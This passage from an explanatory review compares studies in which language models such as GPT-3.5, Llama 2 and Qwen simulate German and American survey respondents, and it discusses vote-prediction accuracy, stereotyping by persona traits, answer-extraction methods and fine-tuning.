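*Vox Populi, Vox AI?* gave GPT-3.5 far more information than Llama 2 received. The personas described 1,905 participants in a GLES survey taken after the 2017 election and included income, religiosity, left-right position, strength of party identification, and views on immigration and inequality. GPT-3.5 named the correct vote 46% of the time. It was biased towards the Greens and the Left, and it underestimated the vote for the FDP and the AfD.

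The next table gives its F1 score for each party and that of a conventional statistical model fitted to the survey answers using the same traits. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, is the share of each party's voters who also identified with that party.

| Party voted for | GPT-3.5 (F1) | Statistical model (F1) | Voters who identify with the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 0.62 | 0.73 | 76% |
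| SPD | 0.52 | 0.67 | 71% |
| Greens | 0.52 | 0.70 | 65% |
| Left | 0.45 | 0.64 | 59% |
| FDP | 0.34 | 0.50 | 38% |
| AfD | 0.33 | 0.58 | 41% |

GPT-3.5's scores closely follow the last column. It mostly predicted that people would vote for the party they identified with, and it predicted poorly when the prompt named no party. The statistical model had an advantage because it was fitted to these same respondents, but its 0.58 for the AfD shows that the other traits contained usable information. For instance, GPT-3.5 had learned that people who want less immigration tend not to vote for the Greens, but not that they are more likely to vote for the AfD.

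The agreement between the two studies on the AfD is partly a coincidence. GPT-3.5 had trouble with AfD voters who didn't identify with the party. Ma and colleagues sort people by the party they lean towards, so their AfD group contains no such voters. Their prompt also names that party, so Llama 2 only had to predict what a person who leans towards the AfD would worry about.

*Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models* (Qi, Lyu and Luo, 2024) reports nearly the opposite ranking for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a closely related model. Qi, Lyu and Luo also had the model predict German votes from GLES personas, but they grouped the results by partisanship and counted how often the prediction matched the individual's actual vote. Agreement was above 0.80 for the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the AfD, and clearly lower for the FDP, the Greens and the Left.

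A high score for the AfD is less surprising on this measure. In the 2017 data, about 94% of AfD identifiers who voted chose their own party, compared with between 73% and 77% for the other five parties. A model that only repeated the party in the prompt would therefore score best on the AfD, even if it captured nothing else about its supporters. Repeating the party wouldn't help with a question about the country's most important problem. Loyalty doesn't explain why the CDU/CSU and the SPD scored so much better than the Greens. Qi and colleagues point to coalition politics, which gives some Germans a reason to vote for a party other than their own.

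They also found that accuracy improved with age and was worst for people between 18 and 30, whereas both Llama 2 and Mixtral matched the youngest adults best. The tasks again differ, and a model may reproduce young people's general concerns fairly well but still fail to predict how a particular young person votes.

Ball and colleagues also found that most models hardly distinguished between groups. Their personas included left-right position but no party. They measured the spread of predicted votes using normalised entropy, where 1 means an even split between the six parties. The tuned version of Qwen 2.5 scored between 0.96 and 0.98 for every group, while the survey values ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 across groups with different left-right positions. The base version of Qwen 2.5 came closest of all 14 models to the real election result, but its entropies didn't match the survey's, so a good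 overall result again coincided with errors within groups.

Too much spread in the probes is compatible with Mixtral's stereotyping, because a model's internal activations could be spread across many parties even when its answers are stereotyped. Mixtral's prompts included each person's party, and each answer gave a single problem, so a slight preference for the environment among Green personas could produce the same answer nearly every time. The probes measure activation for every party at once, including parties the model would never name.

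Across these studies, the models most consistently misrepresent the FDP, a party that the debate about left-wing bias tends to overlook. Its supporters had the largest distance of any party group with Llama 2 and the second largest with both Mixtral and Gemma. GPT-3.5 predicted FDP votes almost as badly as AfD votes, and predictions for the party also scored low in Qi and colleagues' study. Neither biased training data nor cautious tuning is an obvious explanation, because the FDP is economically liberal and near the political centre. Many FDP voters have no firm attachment to the party, which could reasonably explain the errors in the voting studies. But it can't explain why Llama 2 and Mixtral misjudged the concerns of people whose prompts named the FDP.

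## How much depends on the persona details, the answer method and the model

Persona prompts brought Llama 2's answers closer to those in the German survey, but how close depended on which traits the prompt listed. Later work, some of it coauthored by Plank, shows that how researchers extract a model's answer matters at least as much.

### Adding and removing traits

Ma and colleagues ran Llama 2 on the November 2019 wave with 14 versions of the prompt. The shortest gave only the date and the respondent's German citizenship. Six versions each added one of six traits, six included all but one, and one included all six.

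The Jensen-Shannon distance was 0.15 lower with all six traits than with none. It was about 0.29 for the full prompt, which implies about 0.44 for the prompt with no traits. Each trait helped on its own, party and education the most. Prompts with five traits did worse than the full prompt but better than prompts with one, except when the missing trait was party. Without party, the other five did no better than a single trait.

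Nearly all of the net improvement from adding traits came from two topics, health policy and social policy (calculated from the published errors for each topic). Without traits, Llama 2 named health policy in about 23% of its answers and social policy in about 1%, compared with 1% and 25% in the survey. With all six traits, the model's shares were about 3% and 17%. Migration rose only from 7% to just under 10%, compared with 24% in the survey. Llama 2 also named values and political culture more often than survey respondents did, and adding the traits widened that gap from under 4 percentage points to almost 10.

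A health share of 23% in November 2019 looks like the anachronism that spoiled Gemma's results. If so, the traits helped partly by steering Llama 2 away from answers about the pandemic, which they could do even if the model couldn't predict how opinions differ between people. The distance for the whole population doesn't separate this effect from any improvement in predicting those differences.

### How a single trait produces stereotypes

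To calculate Cramér's V for a trait and the answer topics, start from a table with r groups and c topics. Then compare the number of answers in each cell, O, with the number E that would be there if trait and topic were unrelated:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

V = √( χ² / (N · min(r − 1, c − 1)) )

N is the total number of answers. In the simplest case, with two equally large groups and two equally common topics, V is the difference between the shares of the two groups that name the first topic. A V of 0.06 then means that 53% of one group and 47% of the other name it, and a V of 0.42 means that 71% and 29% do.

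These are the values for November 2019:

| Trait | Survey | Llama 2, this trait only | Llama 2, all six traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Party | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| School degree | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Gender | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Vocational degree | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Age | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

When the prompt gave only the region, the link between region and topic was seven times as strong in the model's answers as in the survey. The survey's Cramér's V of 0.06 is probably a little too high, since chance alone produces about 0.04 with this many respondents and topics.

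Ma and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 may treat a trait as especially important when it is the only one in the prompt. That seems plausible, because if the only detail about someone is that they live in East Germany, the obvious answer is something people associate with East Germany. When the party was the only detail, answers within each party also became less varied, with entropy falling by between 0.2 and 1.3 bits.

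The region-only prompt still had a lower distance for the whole population than the prompt with no traits. A researcher who checked only the overall topic shares would have counted it as an improvement, even though it turned East and West Germans into caricatures.

### What this means for reweighting

Argyle and colleagues reweight a model's answers V by taking the mix of backgrounds B from a real survey:

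P(V, B) = P_model(V | B) · P_survey(B)

Adding this up over all backgrounds gives the population's estimated answers. The method depends on an accurate P_model(V | B), but B contains only the traits the researcher lists, so the model has to fill in the rest.

Suppose a model names migration for 50% of AfD supporters and 10% of everyone else, and that 20% of East Germans in the survey lean towards the AfD. (These numbers are invented.) If the prompts include region and party, 18% of the answers for East Germans will be about migration. If they include only region and the model behaves as though 80% of East Germans leaned towards the AfD, the share will be 42%. Having the right number of East Germans in the sample doesn't fix this, because the error is about party, which the prompts leave out.

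In this example the model's answers are consistent, and adding party to the listed traits solves the problem. A worse possibility is that the model has no stable P(V | B), because each added trait changes how much weight the model gives to the others. Ma and colleagues lean towards this view and propose that the order, number and predictive power of the traits interact in complex ways.

Their figures can't show which is right. One could test this by having the model guess the missing traits of many East Germans, putting those guesses into full prompts, and checking whether the combined answers match the region-only ones. If they don't, there is no single distribution to reweight. Either way, the estimate depends on a list of traits that the formula doesn't help choose.

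### Do personas help with other questions?

Taday Morocho and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B and the newer but smaller Qwen3-4B on 31 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, with and without a persona made up of eight traits of a real American respondent. Llama 2 chose the respondent's exact answer 37.0% of the time without a persona and 36.6% with one. Qwen's accuracy rose from 39.1% to 39.8% with a persona. Random guessing would score 27.3%. Neither overall change was statistically significant, so the abstract's statement that personas significantly degrade performance "in many cases" doesn't describe the overall result.

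This is compatible with the gain in the German study, because the American personas contained no party or political ideology, and party was the most useful trait in Germany. The measure also differs. A model with no persona can guess individuals' answers fairly well by always choosing the most common one, but it then gets the distribution badly wrong.

In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) argue that the value of a persona depends on how much people disagree about the question. They extend Plank's idea of human label variation to surveys. They took the ten questions with the least varied answers and the ten with the most varied from each of four surveys, two German and two American. Six Llama and Qwen models then answered as personas with five attributes that the researchers selected separately for each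 question.

On average, the personas improved the match with the human distribution. They worked better on questions that divided people, whereas models without personas did better on questions where people nearly agreed. This may be partly because a model that answers the same prompt thousands of times tends to repeat itself, which matches the human distribution more closely when most people agree. Almost any varied set of personas would add some spread to the answers.

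However, the attributes that correlated most strongly with the human answers gave the best results, better than those the models picked themselves. Fröhling and colleagues didn't test randomly chosen attributes, which would have shown how much of the gain came from variety alone. Their best method also needs existing answers to the same question or a similar one, which a pollster with a new question may not have.

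This result is compatible with the German finding that Llama 2 tended to match a party better when its supporters agreed with each other, because that finding compares groups answering the same question, while Fröhling and colleagues compare different questions.

### Eight ways to get an answer

Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, took their persona formats from earlier studies and varied how the model gives its answer. The team, which includes Plank and Markus Strohmaier, generated 32 million answers with eight methods and ten open-weight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. (They count two Qwen models twice, with and without reasoning.)

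They compared the answers with four surveys. Three are about how people voted in the 2016 American election and the 2017 and 2025 German elections. The fourth has seven questions about social and cultural change in the United States. The 2025 election is useful because its results are unlikely to be in the models' training data.

The table compares each method's results on the 2025 election with those from reading the first-token probabilities. The F1 column is for individuals, and higher is better. The last column is for groups, such as women or people in their forties. It gives the change in total variation distance, which is the share of a group's answers that would have to move to another option to match the survey, so lower is better.

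| Method | How the model answers | F1 | Group distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | Researchers read the probability of each option as the first token | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted first token | The same, with only valid options available | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| Answer prefix | The same, after the words "My answer is" | +0.06 | −0.20 |
| Restricted choice | It names one valid option in a fixed format | +0.22 | −0.29 |
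| Restricted reasoning | It writes out its reasoning, then names an option | +0.20 | −0.31 |
| Stated probabilities | It writes a probability for every option | +0.22 | −0.30 |
| Free text, one label | It writes freely, then sorts its own text into one option | +0.18 | −0.31 |
| Free text, probabilities | It writes freely, then gives each option a probability | +0.18 | −0.32 |

These are averages from a regression that also accounts for the model and option format. Both changes for the restricted first token, and the F1 change for the answer prefix, are too small to distinguish from chance. The poor results of the first-token methods fit the earlier finding that a model's first token often disagrees with what it then writes. When the team reversed or relabelled the options, the largest models' first-token answers were also less consistent, with an agreement (Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect)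 of 0.27, compared with 0.74 for restricted choice.

For both German elections, F1 differed by more than 0.35 between set-ups, even among those that beat randomly shuffled human answers. The set-ups also differ in model size and other settings, so the answer method explains only part of that difference. Using the 70-billion-parameter Llama instead of the 8-billion one raised F1 by about 0.21 on average, roughly as much as switching the answer method from first token to restricted choice. For the American election, the same switch of method raised F1 by 0.15, and the larger Llama was no better than the smaller one. Germany's many parties leave more room for error, so a careless set-up can reduce accuracy more there.

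Stated probabilities do well for groups because they preserve minority answers. Suppose 100 people have the same persona and 70 of them voted for the CDU/CSU. A model that has to name one party may well name the CDU/CSU all 100 times, but a model that gives the party a 70% probability matches the group. Ahnert and colleagues recommend stated probabilities for matching groups. On average the method came first in three of the four surveys, although its advantage for the American election wasn't statistically significant. Three other methods did slightly better on the German election of 2025.

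Reasoning didn't consistently help. With reasoning switched on, the larger Qwen model had a lower average F1 for both German elections but a higher one for the American questions about social change. Ahnert and colleagues point to earlier evidence that written-out reasoning mostly helps with mathematics and logic. They tested only Qwen 3, so newer reasoning models might do better.

We can't infer from these scores how well the models would predict answers about Germany's most important problem. The German personas follow the format of the earlier study of the 2017 vote, so they include party identification, which often reveals most of the answer. Party identification is a much weaker predictor of a free-text topic, with a V of 0.16 in the survey.

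The ranking of the methods may not carry over either, since the survey respondents had no list of options. But a researcher could ask a model for the probability of each of the 16 topics instead of one sentence per persona. This would be worth trying on Mixtral, whose answers for Green supporters varied too little.

### Could models track or predict opinion?

Despite their suggestion about updating models between surveys, Ma and colleagues say that language models can't yet reliably support opinion polling. Predicting the 2024 European Parliament elections was a harder test than matching past surveys, because people had not yet voted.

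In *United in Diversity?* (2025), von der Heyde, Haensch, Ma and colleagues gave three models the backgrounds of 26,000 eligible voters and varied the language and the amount of detail in the prompts. Compared with the election results, the predictions largely failed. Accuracy differed between countries and languages, and the models needed detailed information about people's attitudes. That is a serious problem for anyone hoping to save money, because collecting those attitudes takes a survey. Evidence from outside the United States remains thin. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), a study of Czech voters, notes that nearly all election simulations concern the American two-party system.

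Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested whether a model predicts individuals' answers better than simple statistics do. They gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the traits of respondents to the American General Social Survey and to the World Values Survey in 63 countries. They also fitted four statistical baselines to the answers of other respondents. One just looks up the most common answer among people with the same traits.

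No model beat the strongest baseline in either survey. On the American questions, the best model and the lookup table both got 58.9% of answers right, while a logistic regression got 62.2%. On the international questions, the lookup table got 38.8% right and the best model 27.7%. The models were much better at predicting overall distributions, especially when they stated probabilities instead of picking one answer, which is consistent with the results of Ahnert and colleagues.

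The models also exaggerated the influence of people's traits, as Llama 2 did with region and gender. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. Cramér's V, another measure of association, also showed this exaggeration. These prompts listed seven traits, so a long list doesn't reliably prevent stereotyping. Using a more capable model doesn't either, at least among the four tested, since Sonnet exaggerated more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. None of the four is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the result may not hold for those.

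The baselines had the big advantage of access to thousands of real answers to the same questions. A model would be most useful for new questions, where nobody has the answers needed to build such a lookup table. But nobody can check the model's answers to those questions without running the survey.

### Training on part of a survey

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of the task, gives it some of the information that the baselines have. In *Learning from Convenience Samples*, Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small Llama 3 models on data from some participants in the 2017 German election survey and had them predict how other participants voted. They compared the results with those of conventional statistical classifiers and of language models without this fine-tuning, including GPT-4o.

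When 80% of the participants were available for training, the fine-tuned models clearly beat the untrained ones but only matched the classifiers, which need far less computing power. With random samples of roughly 5% to 40%, the fine-tuned Llama did better than the classifiers. The more interesting tests used unrepresentative samples:

- **Students (6% of participants):** the two larger fine-tuned Llamas came much closer to the real vote shares than the classifiers did.
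- **Residents of Thuringia, an eastern state (5%):** the largest fine-tuned Llama predicted individual votes better than the classifiers, but its vote shares were about as accurate as theirs.
- **Unemployed people (2%):** fine-tuning no longer helped, and GPT-4o without any training was marginally the best.

Removing party identification made every method worse and hurt the untrained models most. Testing without it is more realistic, because people who don't say how they voted often don't name a party either. Even the best models often had an F1 below 0.6 with the unrepresentative samples. Holtdirk and colleagues made these samples by selecting people from a good survey, but people who volunteer for a real online poll may differ in ways that the listed traits don't capture.

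Fine-tuning therefore seems more useful for getting more out of a small or skewed survey than for replacing one. Ahnert and colleagues similarly see promise in using models to test questionnaires in advance and fill in missing answers, but warn that predicting survey results directly could distort public opinion, particularly that of marginalised groups. They also raise a privacy objection to filling in missing answers, since some people chose not to answer.

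Testing questionnaires seems the safest of these uses, because its purpose is to find bad questions and the shares don't have to be right. But it works only if the same problems in a question affect both models' and people's answers. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the two Claude models changed about 10% of their predictions on the American questions, compared with 1% to 3% when given the same prompt again. A survey designer who saw such a change would have to try the question on people to tell whether the fault was in the question or in the model.
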